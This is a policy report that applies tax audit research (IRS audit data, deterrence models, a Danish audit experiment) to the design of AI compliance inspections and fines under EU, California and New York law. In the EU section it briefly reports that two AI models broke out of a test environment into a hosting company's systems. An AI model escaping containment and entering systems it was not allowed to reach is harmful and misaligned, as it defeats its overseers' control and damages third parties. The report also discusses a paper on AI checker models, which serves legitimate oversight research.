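# What tax audit research implies for designing AI compliance inspections

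## How tax audits and AI inspections work today

In a tax audit, a tax authority checks whether a taxpayer has reported income correctly and paid the tax due on it. Tax authorities audit only a small share of taxpayers. Fear of an audit is only one of the reasons the rest pay, and economists have studied for more than fifty years how much it contributes. Much of their work concerns the tax gap, the difference between the tax that people and companies legally owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time.

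Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) are beginning to do similar work. Since August 2026, the European Union has had the power to demand documents from developers, the companies that train AI models, and to test their models. In this report, an inspection is any such check of whether a developer follows the rules, from a single written request to a long visit with access to the models. AI inspection has almost no track record to show what works, but tax auditing has a long one, and tax authorities face some of the same decisions about whom to check, how closely, and what to do when they find a violation.

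### From the tax return to the appeal

A US tax audit starts from a return on which the taxpayer has calculated the tax. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) processed almost 162.8 million individual income tax returns in fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025, according to its *Data Book, 2025* (2026). Computers first check each return for arithmetic errors and compare it with third-party reports, the forms on which employers, banks and others state what they paid the taxpayer. The IRS received 4.5 billion of these forms that year. If a return doesn't match the reports, the IRS writes to the taxpayer, and if someone has filed no return, it can construct one from the reports. In fiscal 2025 it closed 987,460 mismatch cases and 592,773 missing-return cases, none of which it counts as audits.

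An audit proper, or "examination", begins with selection. The IRS picks some returns by random sampling and others by computerised screening, according to its *Compliance presence*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, described the newer screening tools in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In most of them, a model gives the case a risk score or recommends an audit, and an official then decides whether to open one. *Audits by Mail*, a guide from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the office that helps taxpayers deal with the IRS, explains that selection is not an accusation.

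The IRS opens audits by letter, not by telephone, and conducts most of them by mail. The letter identifies the items in question, such as a deduction or a credit, and the taxpayer sends in records to support them. In an account that uses figures from fiscal 2018, the IRS put its cost for a mail audit at about $150. In-person audits take more skill. In an office audit, a tax compliance officer with some accounting training interviews the taxpayer at an IRS office and generally does not travel to inspect the taxpayer's books. In a field audit, a revenue agent goes to the taxpayer's home, business or accountant's office and examines the financial records there.

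Audits in person lead to much more recommended tax than audits by mail. The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal 2025. It conducted 81% of them by mail, and examiners recommended $7.7 billion in additional tax from these. The other 19%, which the agency calls field audits, led to recommendations of $19.1 billion. The average was roughly $19,000 for each audit by mail and $200,000 for each field audit. This gap overstates what a visit adds, because the IRS sends its agents to larger and more complicated returns, and the recommended tax has not necessarily been collected. Still, an authority that counted only the number of audits would badly misjudge which kind produces most of its results.

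At the end of an audit, the IRS either accepts the return as filed or proposes changes. For tax year 2021, about 13% of closed audits of individuals ended with no change, but the share was 43% among people with incomes of $10 million or more. A no-change result can mean that the taxpayer was honest or that the auditor missed something, and the statistics don't show which. Audits can also lead to refunds, as 16,158 did in fiscal 2025, for a total of $10.4 billion.

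A taxpayer who accepts the proposed changes pays the missing tax with interest, and often a penalty set as a percentage of the underpayment. Prosecution is rare, and the IRS completed only 1,085 criminal investigations into tax crimes involving legal sources of income in fiscal 2025. A taxpayer who disagrees can appeal inside the IRS and then go to the Tax Court, a district court or the Court of Federal Claims (IRS, *Examination of Returns, Appeal Rights, and Claims for Refund*, 2013). Only 2.5% of taxpayers rejected the examiner's findings in fiscal 2025, but their cases accounted for $12.6 billion of the $26.8 billion in recommended tax. Disputes are concentrated among taxpayers who have a lot at stake and can afford lawyers, and every large AI developer is in that position.

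### Audit rates and the 2025 staff cuts

By the end of fiscal 2025, the IRS had examined 0.36% of individual returns and 0.57% of corporation returns for tax years 2015 to 2023. Rates vary widely around these averages. The table uses IRS figures to compare tax year 2018 with 2021, the latest year for which the normal time limit on opening an audit has passed.

| Type of return | Returns filed for 2021 | Audited, tax year 2018 | Audited, tax year 2021 |
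|---|---|---|---|
| All individuals | 161.2 million | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Individuals claiming the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers | 32.2 million | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Individuals with income of $10 million or more | 51,250 | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| All corporations | 1.56 million | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Corporations with assets of $5 billion to under $20 billion | 932 | 34.2% | 18.5% |
| Corporations with assets of $20 billion or more | 512 | 62.5% | 35.9% |

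The last row of the table is the closest tax equivalent to the market for advanced AI. It covers a few hundred very large companies, each with a substantial chance of an audit in any year. Even for these companies, the audit rate fell by more than two fifths over three tax years. At the other end of the table, people who claim the credit for low-paid workers are audited at more than twice the average rate. Their returns suit cheap audits by mail, so the high rate doesn't show much about how closely auditors examine each return.

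Staffing has since dropped sharply. Congress gave the IRS extra money in 2022, and the number of examination and collection staff rose from 20,098 at the end of fiscal 2023 to 27,217 a year later. It then fell to 19,612 by the end of fiscal 2025 and to 17,517 by 10 January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the agency's watchdog, counted 31,273 departures from the IRS as a whole between January 2025 and January 2026 in its *Snapshot Report* (2026). That was about 30% of the workforce, and most left through government offers of paid resignation or early retirement. About a third of revenue agents left. The IRS's own count shows a smaller fall, from 10,736 revenue agents in September 2024 to 8,609 in September 2025, but it stops several months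 earlier.

Because it had fewer auditors, the IRS opened 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than in the year before, and 27% fewer audits of people with incomes above $400,000. The division for small businesses and the self-employed paused new audits from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September (The Fiscal Times, *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts*, 2026). Revenue from audits fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion.

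Total tax receipts nevertheless reached a record $5.3 trillion, but this doesn't mean that audits are unimportant. Receipts also depend on incomes and tax rates, employers withhold much of the tax before workers can evade it, and many taxpayers had filed for 2024 before the cuts were widely visible. TIGTA expects the cuts' effects to become more apparent over time.

IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits would later make it harder to select returns, because the agency would have too little data on audit results to train new selection models or retrain old ones after a change in the law. One official said the IRS might not deploy a model that ranks returns for audit, because the programme might no longer have the staff to carry out the audits. A new AI inspectorate starts in much the same position. It has no past cases from which to learn where violations are likely, and a better ranking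 of suspects is of little use without inspectors to investigate them.

### How researchers measure what audits do

Researchers rely on four kinds of evidence to judge whether audits make people more honest, because the number of audits and the money they bring in do not show this.

In laboratory games, volunteers, often students, earn money, declare their earnings to the experimenter and pay "tax" on what they declare. They know the odds of a check and the size of the fine. The experimenter knows everyone's true income and can change one rule at a time, which no tax authority can do. But the sums are small, and participants don't risk losing a business or a reputation.

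Randomised letter experiments test how real taxpayers respond to messages from the tax authority. The authority sends a message, such as a warning that an audit is likely, to people chosen at random, and researchers compare their next returns with those of people who received a neutral letter or none. This measures the response to a threat, but not the effect of an actual audit or how long the threat would keep working if no audit followed.

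When a tax authority assigns audits at random, researchers can estimate how much evasion there is among taxpayers in general, excluding any that the auditors fail to find. They can also follow the audited group in later years to measure specific deterrence, which is how being audited changes a taxpayer's own behaviour.

In a natural experiment, a new rule, a size threshold or an administrative accident, rather than a researcher, raises the chance of an audit for some taxpayers but not for similar ones. Natural experiments are often the best evidence available on large companies. They can also capture general deterrence, which is the effect that the existence of inspections has on the behaviour of those who have not been inspected. The evidence is convincing only to the extent that the two groups would otherwise have behaved alike.

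In *Tax Compliance and Enforcement*, a survey of the field that excludes laboratory studies, Slemrod (2018) attributes the field's rapid growth over the preceding decade partly to better access to tax records and partly to tax authorities agreeing to run trials with academics. He makes two points that matter for applying this research to AI. First, people are deterred by the audit risk they perceive, which may differ from the real risk. Second, the usual economic model of evasion, in which a cautious individual weighs a gamble, fits individuals and small owner-run businesses well but fits big businesses less clearly. Developers of advanced AI are mostly big businesses, so a finding about large corporations should count for more here than an equally careful finding about self-employed people.

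### AI inspection in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and serve as the basis for many products. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all providers must document certain information about their models, put a copyright policy in place and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, must also address the danger of large-scale harm, for instance from cyberattacks, biological or chemical incidents, or loss of control over the AI. These duties have applied since August 2025, but *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) notes that the Commission could not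 investigate, order corrections or impose fines for the first year. Its powers to do so began on 2 August 2026.

Three articles of the Act set out the steps, in an order that resembles a tax audit. Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Refusing is itself punishable, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Much of the documentation stays with the provider until the Commission asks for it, so a first request gets the Commission some of the kind of information that a tax authority already has from a filed return.

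Under Article 92, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to determine whether the provider complies. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation.

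Under Article 93, the Commission may require a provider to meet its obligations or to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, and it may restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A provider can contest a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

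Few people are available to use these powers. In the months before August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament in a reply that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 28 July 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The two numbers may reflect different dates or different ways of counting posts. By either count, about 40 people are responsible for examining the most advanced models on the European market.

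The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and asked about safety, security and how the companies train their models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the Office, describes the Office's approach up to August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to have their paperwork ready.

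The requests followed several hacking incidents involving AI models. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incidents may have influenced the questions, but the requests went to more than 30 companies on three continents, so they look more like a first survey of the industry than an investigation of particular companies. As of early December 2026, no model evaluation, corrective order or fine under the new powers appears to have become public. In tax terms, the AI Office has carried out a large round of mail audits but, as far as is publicly known, no field audits yet.

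### California and New York

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states, while the federal government relies on voluntary commitments. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and California's attorney general enforces it through civil penalties.

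New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar design. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them, while the attorney general brings cases in court. Neither state has routine inspections comparable to tax audits. Both rely chiefly on what developers publish and report about themselves, and on the threat of a lawsuit if those disclosures are false.

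By headcount, the EU's AI inspectors are far better placed than tax auditors. The AI Office has about one member of its safety unit for every company that received a request, while the IRS has one revenue agent for roughly 25,000 returns. The AI Office can write to every significant developer every year. Reading the answers is harder, and testing whether they are true is harder still, since a serious evaluation of a single advanced model could occupy several specialists for weeks and developers release new models several times a year. Close inspections are therefore what is in short supply, which raises the question of what a regulator can achieve if it can look closely at only a few developers.

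## Setting the penalty against the chance of being caught

A regulator that can inspect only a few developers closely can still deter the others if the penalty for a violation is large enough. The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its standard form in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. In his account, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the theory to tax evasion in 1972, and Shlomo Yitzhaki changed one of their assumptions in 1974. Their work gives a simple condition for how large a penalty must be at a given chance of being caught.

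### The deterrence condition

Suppose a developer can gain an amount g by breaking a rule, for instance by skipping safety tests to release a model sooner. The regulator inspects the developer in a given year with probability q, and an inspection uncovers a violation, if there is one, with probability d, the finding rate. The detection probability is therefore q × d. If a regulator inspects half of all developers each year, and its inspections uncover 40% of the violations at those developers, it detects 20% of all violations.

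A developer that escapes detection keeps g. One that doesn't must pay a fine F and give back a share r of the gain, where r lies between 0 (it keeps everything) and 1 (it returns everything). On average, the violation brings in:

(1 − qd) × g + qd × (g − rg − F) = g − qd × (F + rg)

A risk-neutral developer cares only about this average and not about how far the outcome might stray from it. It complies when the average is zero or less, which means when:

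qd × (F + rg) ≥ g

Dividing both sides by the bracket gives the detection probability that the regulator needs, which is g / (F + rg).

In tax, the gain g is the unpaid tax. On detection, the authority collects all of it, so r = 1, and adds a penalty equal to a fraction f of it, so F = f × g. The gain then cancels out, and the condition becomes p × (1 + f) ≥ 1, where p is the detection probability. US law sets the usual penalty for a careless or substantial understatement at 20% of the unpaid tax, and the civil penalty for fraud at 75%. The first would require a detection probability of at least 1/1.2, or 83%, and the second at least 1/1.75, or 57%.

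Real audit rates for ordinary taxpayers are far below that. At the 0.36% audit rate for individual returns, the penalty would have to be about 277 times the evaded tax, even if every audit found everything. For corporations with assets of $20 billion or more, a penalty of 60% of the evaded tax would have been enough at the audit rate for tax year 2018, again assuming perfect audits. By tax year 2021 their audit rate had fallen, and the penalty would have had to be 179%.

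Most people dislike risk, and one might expect this to make them honest at much lower penalties. Allingham and Sandmo showed that it doesn't, at least for the decision whether to cheat at all. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, a later review of the theory, restates the argument. A taxpayer hides an amount of income e from a tax at rate t. If the authority discovers it, the taxpayer pays a higher rate θ on the hidden part. The taxpayer chooses e to make this as large as possible:

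(1 − p) × U(Y) + p × U(Z)

Here Y is income after tax if the evasion goes undiscovered, Z is income after tax and penalty if it is discovered, and U measures how much a given income is worth to the taxpayer. An extra euro is worth more to a risk-averse evader who is caught than to one who isn't, which makes large gambles unattractive. But a taxpayer who has hidden nothing has the same income in both outcomes, so an extra euro is worth the same in both. Hiding the first euro therefore pays whenever t > p × θ, however risk-averse the taxpayer is. Risk aversion limits how much people evade, but it doesn't explain why so many evade nothing.

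Yitzhaki made the penalty proportional to the evaded tax, as it is in many countries, rather than to the hidden income. The tax rate then drops out of the condition, because a higher rate raises the gain from evasion and the fine by the same proportion. As Slemrod explains, a tax increase then affects evasion only by making taxpayers poorer, and so generally less willing to gamble. Similarly, an AI penalty set as a multiple of the violator's gain rises with that gain, whereas a fixed penalty deters less as breaking the rule becomes more profitable.

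Becker concluded from the theory that the cheapest policy would be to catch almost nobody and impose enormous fines on the few who are caught, an idea that still tempts governments. For a risk-neutral offender, only the product of probability and punishment matters, so a regulator could halve its detection rate, double the fine and deter just as many violations. Fewer inspections would save money, while a larger fine only transfers it. The case is stronger still if offenders dislike risk, since a large fine frightens them more than a proportionate rise in the odds of detection.

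### Why most taxpayers are honest anyway

If the condition described real taxpayers, nearly all of them would cheat. Sandmo gives the example of a penalty rate at twice the normal tax rate. Evasion then pays whenever the chance of detection is below one half, and realistic estimates of audit frequency are well below one in ten. Yet most people in rich countries pay most of what they owe. Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein (1998), in *Tax Compliance*, a survey of the research up to that time, considered this the most significant documented conflict between the standard model and real behaviour. They wrote that the model "greatly over-predicts noncompliance", in a passage quoted by Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2009), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*

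The best-supported explanation is that the audit rate is a poor measure of the chance of detection. The tax authority's computers compare returns with third-party reports, so an employee who hides a salary is almost certain to be caught even without an audit. Kleven and colleagues tested this explanation in a large Danish experiment with randomized audits and found that evasion was concentrated in income that no third party reported.

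They also point out that the chance of detection usually rises with the amount hidden. Hiding one more euro then puts at risk all the euros already hidden. In their version of the model, a taxpayer stops adding to the hidden amount at the point where:

p × (1 + f) × (1 + ε) = 1

The symbol ε is the percentage by which the probability of detection rises when hidden income grows by 1%. With a 20% penalty and a 20% chance of detection, the taxpayer stops hiding more income once ε reaches about 3.2. So a low audit rate and a mild penalty can keep evasion small, provided that large-scale evasion is much easier to detect than small-scale evasion.

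Taxpayers may also overestimate the risk. Sandmo cites evidence that their estimates of the chance of being caught can be much higher than the true figure, which would bring their behaviour closer to the model. Many people are also honest, or would be ashamed to be found out. Sandmo adds this to the theory by requiring the gain from evasion to make up for the discomfort of cheating as well as the expected penalty. Researchers disagree about how much weight honesty deserves. In the Danish data, personal characteristics such as age, sex and place of residence, which may reflect social and cultural attitudes, explained little about evasion compared with whether a person had income that no third party reported.

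AI regulators can expect less help from any of these. They don't yet have an industry-wide equivalent of the employer's report to check whether developers ran the safety tests they describe. A company with a legal department is less likely than a private individual to overestimate the risk of an inspection for long, especially in an industry so small that news of each investigation would spread quickly. Conscience does matter inside companies, since employees may refuse to take part in a violation or may report it. Large violations may also come to light through accidents and leaks, much as large-scale tax evasion does. But a skipped test that never causes an accident can stay hidden indefinitely. For such violations, the simple condition is probably a better guide to how AI developers will behave than to how taxpayers will.

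### How people respond to audits and to fines

The theory gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Kleven and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that volunteers in laboratory tax games consistently declare more income when audits are more likely or fines are higher. However, Alm, Jackson and McKee found in 1992 that both effects were quite small when they set the audit rate and the fine at realistic levels. The games therefore tend to produce more evasion than exists in practice, and the theory also predicts too much. One likely reason is that the games usually have no employer or bank to report the player's income.

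The evidence is mixed on whether the size of the penalty or the chance of being caught matters more. An early tax game by Friedland, Maital and Rutenberg (1978) suggested that a large fine deters better than a high chance of detection. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which usually found that the chance of conviction had the larger effect. In his model, people who dislike risk react more strongly to a larger fine, people who enjoy it react more strongly to a higher chance of conviction, and risk-neutral people react equally to both. Students playing for small sums and people who commit robberies may well differ in their attitudes to risk, which could explain the different results. We can't infer much from either group about how a company with a board and a compliance department would react.

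Outside the laboratory, much more is known about audits than about penalties. A tax authority can assign audits at random, but a legislature normally sets one scale of penalties for everybody, so researchers have no similar group facing different penalties to compare. Older studies compared regions with different audit rates, and some found less evasion where audits were more common. But governments often send more auditors to places where evasion is already a problem, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Kleven and colleagues note that two major surveys of this research doubted whether any available statistical method had solved the problem. There is good reason to believe that higher penalties deter some violations, but there is no reliable estimate of how many would be prevented by doubling the maximum AI fine.

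The response of large companies is especially uncertain. Slemrod suggests that big public companies should act as if they were risk-neutral. Their shareholders usually own pieces of many companies, so a fine on one company is a small part of each investor's wealth, whereas an individual who loses a tax case may lose a house. If this is right, findings from individual taxpayers overstate how much a small chance of a large fine would deter an AI developer. When evasion is profitable on average, the risk may still lead a cautious individual to hide only a little income, but it would not restrain a risk-neutral company.

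Real companies don't fit this description perfectly. Managers can lose their jobs over a scandal even when the violation was a good bet for shareholders, and a founder with most of a fortune in one company can't spread the risk. Companies also face unofficial penalties. Slemrod describes work with Michelle Hanlon that found that companies' share prices fell on average when news emerged that they had used tax shelters. Retailers' shares fell more, perhaps because retailers depend more on public goodwill. An AI developer that sells to hospitals, banks and governments might lose contracts after a serious finding, which would add to F in the condition. A regulator can increase this loss at little cost by publishing its findings, but it can't rely on the effect because some investors may take an aggressive attitude to the rules as a sign of good management.

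### Maximum fines in AI law

The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models far more than California or New York can. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. For a young company with €50 million in sales, that is 30% of a year's turnover.

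Basing the maximum fine on the preceding year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's sales triple in a year, the maximum fine amounts to 1% of its current turnover. The cap also does not rise with the gain from a violation, which may be many times the developer's past sales if the violation helps it win a new market.

The Commission can fine a provider if it shows that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's substantive rules, ignored a corrective measure, refused access to a model, failed to answer a request for information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The same maximum fine applies to all of these violations, but some are much easier to detect than others. The Commission knows at once when a developer refuses access, so the probability of detection is 100% and even a moderate fine can make refusal a bad choice. A misleading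 answer may go unnoticed. A developer with something to hide therefore chooses between a certain fine for refusing and an uncertain one for deceiving, and deceiving will often look better unless someone checks the answers.

The maximum fines in the United States are far smaller. California's SB 53 sets a limit of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, according to the penalty section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). The penalty applies to large developers that don't publish or submit a required document, make a prohibited false statement, don't report an incident or break their own safety framework. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) lists the same four kinds of violation for the RAISE Act, with limits of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act gives private parties no right to sue over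 violations. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that borrows many of its core duties from these two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Both California and New York had considered much higher limits. An analysis from the California Legislature lists an amendment to SB 53 that cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's original limits were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before an amendment brought them closer to California's. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30% for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.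 That design was closer to Yitzhaki's, because the penalty would have grown with the size of the project.

The penalty provisions in force in the EU and California do not include a separate power to take back what the developer gained, and neither does New York's. A tax authority first collects the unpaid tax and then adds the penalty. An AI regulator has only the fine, unless it can recover the gain through another power or law. In the deterrence condition, r is therefore 1 for tax and close to 0 for AI.

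### A violation worth €200 million

For example, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion might make €200 million by releasing a model before finishing the required risk assessment. That is less than four days' turnover, so a few weeks' lead over a rival could plausibly be worth as much. Under the EU Act, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. If the developer keeps the gain, the probability of detection has to be one third (200/600) for the expected fine to equal the gain. If it also has to give the gain back, it loses €800 million when caught, so a probability of one quarter is enough.

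The table repeats the calculation for other penalties. It treats a dollar as roughly equal to a euro and assumes a single violation. The row for SB 1047 also assumes that the computing power for training cost €500 million.

| Penalty | Amount | Detection needed if the developer keeps the gain | Detection needed if it gives the gain back |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, maximum | €600 million | 33% | 25% |
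| EU AI Act, one tenth of the maximum | €60 million | Cannot deter | 77% |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), later violation | 150 million | Cannot deter | 57% |
| RAISE Act before amendment, later violation | 30 million | Cannot deter | 87% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | 3 million | Cannot deter | 98.5% |
| SB 53, or RAISE Act, first violation | 1 million | Cannot deter | 99.5% |

A fine of 1 million cannot deter this violation, because even a developer that is certain to be caught still comes out €199 million ahead. Deterrence becomes possible if the regulator also recovers the gain, but it must then catch nearly every violator. The amendments made less difference than the headlines might suggest, because even New York's original $30 million limit would have needed recovery of the gain and 87% detection.

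The state laws could have more effect if a court counted one course of conduct as many violations. At $1 million each, 200 violations would cancel the gain and 600 would match the EU's maximum. A court might find that many if a developer repeatedly broke its safety framework, but this seems unlikely for one missing assessment. The low limits still make sense for small offences. If a developer saves $50,000 by publishing a report late, a $1 million fine deters it even when the chance of being caught is only 5%.

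The same condition gives the largest violation that a given level of inspection deters. If the Commission detects 10% of violations, the maximum fine of €600 million deters this developer from violations worth up to €60 million, or up to about €67 million if the Commission also recovers the gain. At 25% detection, the limits are €150 million without recovery and €200 million with it. Recovery adds little deterrence when detection is rare and much more when it is common, so it complements good inspections but cannot replace them.

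If evidence of a violation survives and the regulator has an independent 10% chance of finding it in each of four years, the overall chance of detection is about 34%, just above the one third that the example requires. Rules that oblige developers to keep test records for years, together with long time limits for bringing a case, can therefore partly substitute for a higher inspection rate, but only if later inspections look at past conduct as well as the current model.

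### What limits a fine

Becker's cheap solution of rare detection and enormous fines is weaker in practice because violators seldom expect to pay the legal maximum. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very severe. The EU Act requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, to keep the fine proportionate, and to take into account any commitments the provider has made, including under codes of practice. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If a developer in the €200 million example expects to pay only a tenth of the maximum, the EU fine, like the American ones, works only if the gain is also recovered.

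Many findings may not lead to a fine. Sandmo points out that a court may not accept the authority's case, whereas the simplest version of the theory treats discovery and punishment as the same event. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool and may hold more of them now that it has formal powers. These talks may well fix problems sooner than a legal case would. But if half of the violations the Office finds end in talks without a penalty, the detection probability needed in the example doubles from one third to two thirds. An inspectorate can preserve most of the benefit by offering this treatment only for minor or honest mistakes.

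Delay also reduces a fine's deterrent effect. Slemrod notes that a punishment should count at its present value, meaning what a future loss is worth to the violator today. For a developer that discounts future money at 10% a year, a €600 million fine four years after the violation is equivalent to about €410 million now, so the detection probability needed to deter the violation rises from 33% to 49%. At 20% a year, a rate more typical of a company with highly profitable uses for its cash, it rises to 69%. Charging interest on the fine from the date of the violation would remove much of the developer's gain from delay.

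Some developers can't pay a large fine. A company can't lose more than it owns, so once the fine exceeds its assets, raising it further has no effect on its owners. A start-up that will close within months unless its next model succeeds has especially little to fear from a penalty that arrives years later. Large fines can also harm the public. Sandmo quotes Adam Smith's complaint in 1776 that penalties for tax evasion often ruined people and deprived the community of the use of their capital. A regulator might likewise hesitate to bankrupt a developer whose products thousands of businesses use. Developers that can't pay, or that a regulator is reluctant to bankrupt, may need closer inspection before release because the threat of a later fine is weak.

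### When higher fines lead to fewer inspections

The deterrence condition takes the inspection probability as given. In practice, an inspectorate decides how much to inspect, and its decision may depend on how many violations it expects to find. Economists study this as an inspection game, in which the inspector and the inspected each respond to the other. Suppose an inspection costs the inspectorate c, catching a violator is worth v to it, and an inspection always finds any violation. If all developers complied, inspections would waste money and the inspectorate would stop. Developers would then start to break the rules, and inspections would become worthwhile again.

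In theory, the game settles where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. Developers are indifferent between complying and violating when the expected fine equals the gain, so q = g / F. The inspectorate is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the share of violators equals c / v. Because the fine appears only in the first formula, doubling it from €600 million to €1.2 billion in the example lowers the inspection probability from one third to one sixth but doesn't change the share of developers that break the rules.

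*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a result of this form for a pair of AI models in training, one of which answers questions while the other decides whether to check the answers. The checker also incurs an extra loss whenever it checks a good answer. For an inspectorate, the equivalent would be the complaints and lawsuits that follow an inspection of a compliant developer. If a catch is worth 10 and an inspection costs 1, compliance is 90% without this extra loss and 75% when each inspection of a compliant developer brings an extra loss of 2. So cheaper inspections, or legal protection for inspectors who act in good faith, could raise compliance where a higher fine would not.

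The result holds only if the inspectorate decides each time whether an inspection is worth the trouble. If a legislature funds a fixed number of inspections, or the law requires one for each major model, the inspectorate can't cut back when violations become rare, so higher fines deter again. The players may also never reach the balance in the game. Agarwal and colleagues show that the balance in their game is not generally stable, which is why they keep adjusting the rewards in their system. In practice, a finance ministry that sees large fines in the law and few violations in the statistics may conclude that it can save money on inspectors. Legislators who raise the maximum fine should therefore also protect the inspection budget.

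### Restricting or withdrawing a model

The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which can be a heavier penalty than any fine it may impose. Suppose that one model brings in half of the €20 billion developer's turnover, or about €830 million a month, and that a third of those sales are in the EU. Each month off the EU market would then cost the developer about €280 million in sales. Three months would cost it more in sales than the maximum fine, although the loss in profit would be smaller. Withdrawal also ends the developer's future gain from the violation, which partly makes up for the Commission's lack of power to recover gains. It also works on a company that has no money to pay a fine, because the company loses the chance to earn money from the model.

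Restricting the model also protects the public directly, which a fine does only indirectly. If an unfinished risk assessment turns out to conceal a real danger, the regulator can order the developer to restrict the model while it completes the assessment. A developer that ignores the order risks a further fine, and the violation is usually easy to detect.

Withdrawing a model harms people who have done nothing wrong, such as businesses that have built products on it and lose service. The more customers a model has, the more pressure the regulator faces to back down. Wilson Sonsini describes withdrawal as a measure for serious cases. A developer may reasonably doubt that the Commission would ever use it against a model that much of European industry relies on, in which case the threat adds little to deterrence. Smaller steps are more credible, such as a ban on new customers, a block on one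 dangerous function or a delay to the next release. Recall is also of limited use for models that anyone can download, since the developer can't retrieve the copies.

The penalty sections of SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide only for monetary penalties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a draft federal bill that would let the national government block models and override state AI laws. Blocking a release has an advantage over withdrawing a model later, because no customers depend on the model yet and each week of delay shrinks the lead the developer hoped to gain. But a regulator can block a release only if it finds the problem before the release date.

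## Collecting reports from parties other than the developer

People other than inspectors can also find a violation in time. Employers, banks and customers know much of what a taxpayer earned, and tax authorities learn far more from their reports than from audits. Third-party reports raise the probability of detection without taking up inspectors' time. In the €200 million example, the EU's maximum fine deters the developer only if the regulator detects at least a third of violations. If inspections detect 10%, reports from other parties need an independent 26% chance of exposing a violation to bring the total to a third.

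### The Danish audit experiment

The clearest evidence on third-party reports comes from an experiment Kleven and colleagues ran with the Danish tax authority. Danish employers, banks and pension funds report directly to the authority, which uses their reports to fill in most of the return before the taxpayer sees it. The researchers randomly split a representative sample of 42,784 taxpayers in half. Without warning, the authority thoroughly audited the returns that one half filed in 2007, and it audited nobody in the other half.

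In the 2010 draft of their paper on the audits, Kleven and colleagues put the evasion rate at 0.3% for income that a third party had reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer had reported. In the version published in 2011, they describe the first rate as "close to zero" and the second as "substantial". Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so the draft's rates imply that Danes evaded tax on about 2% of their income. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), the 5% of income that third parties did not report accounted for 87% of the evasion that auditors detected.

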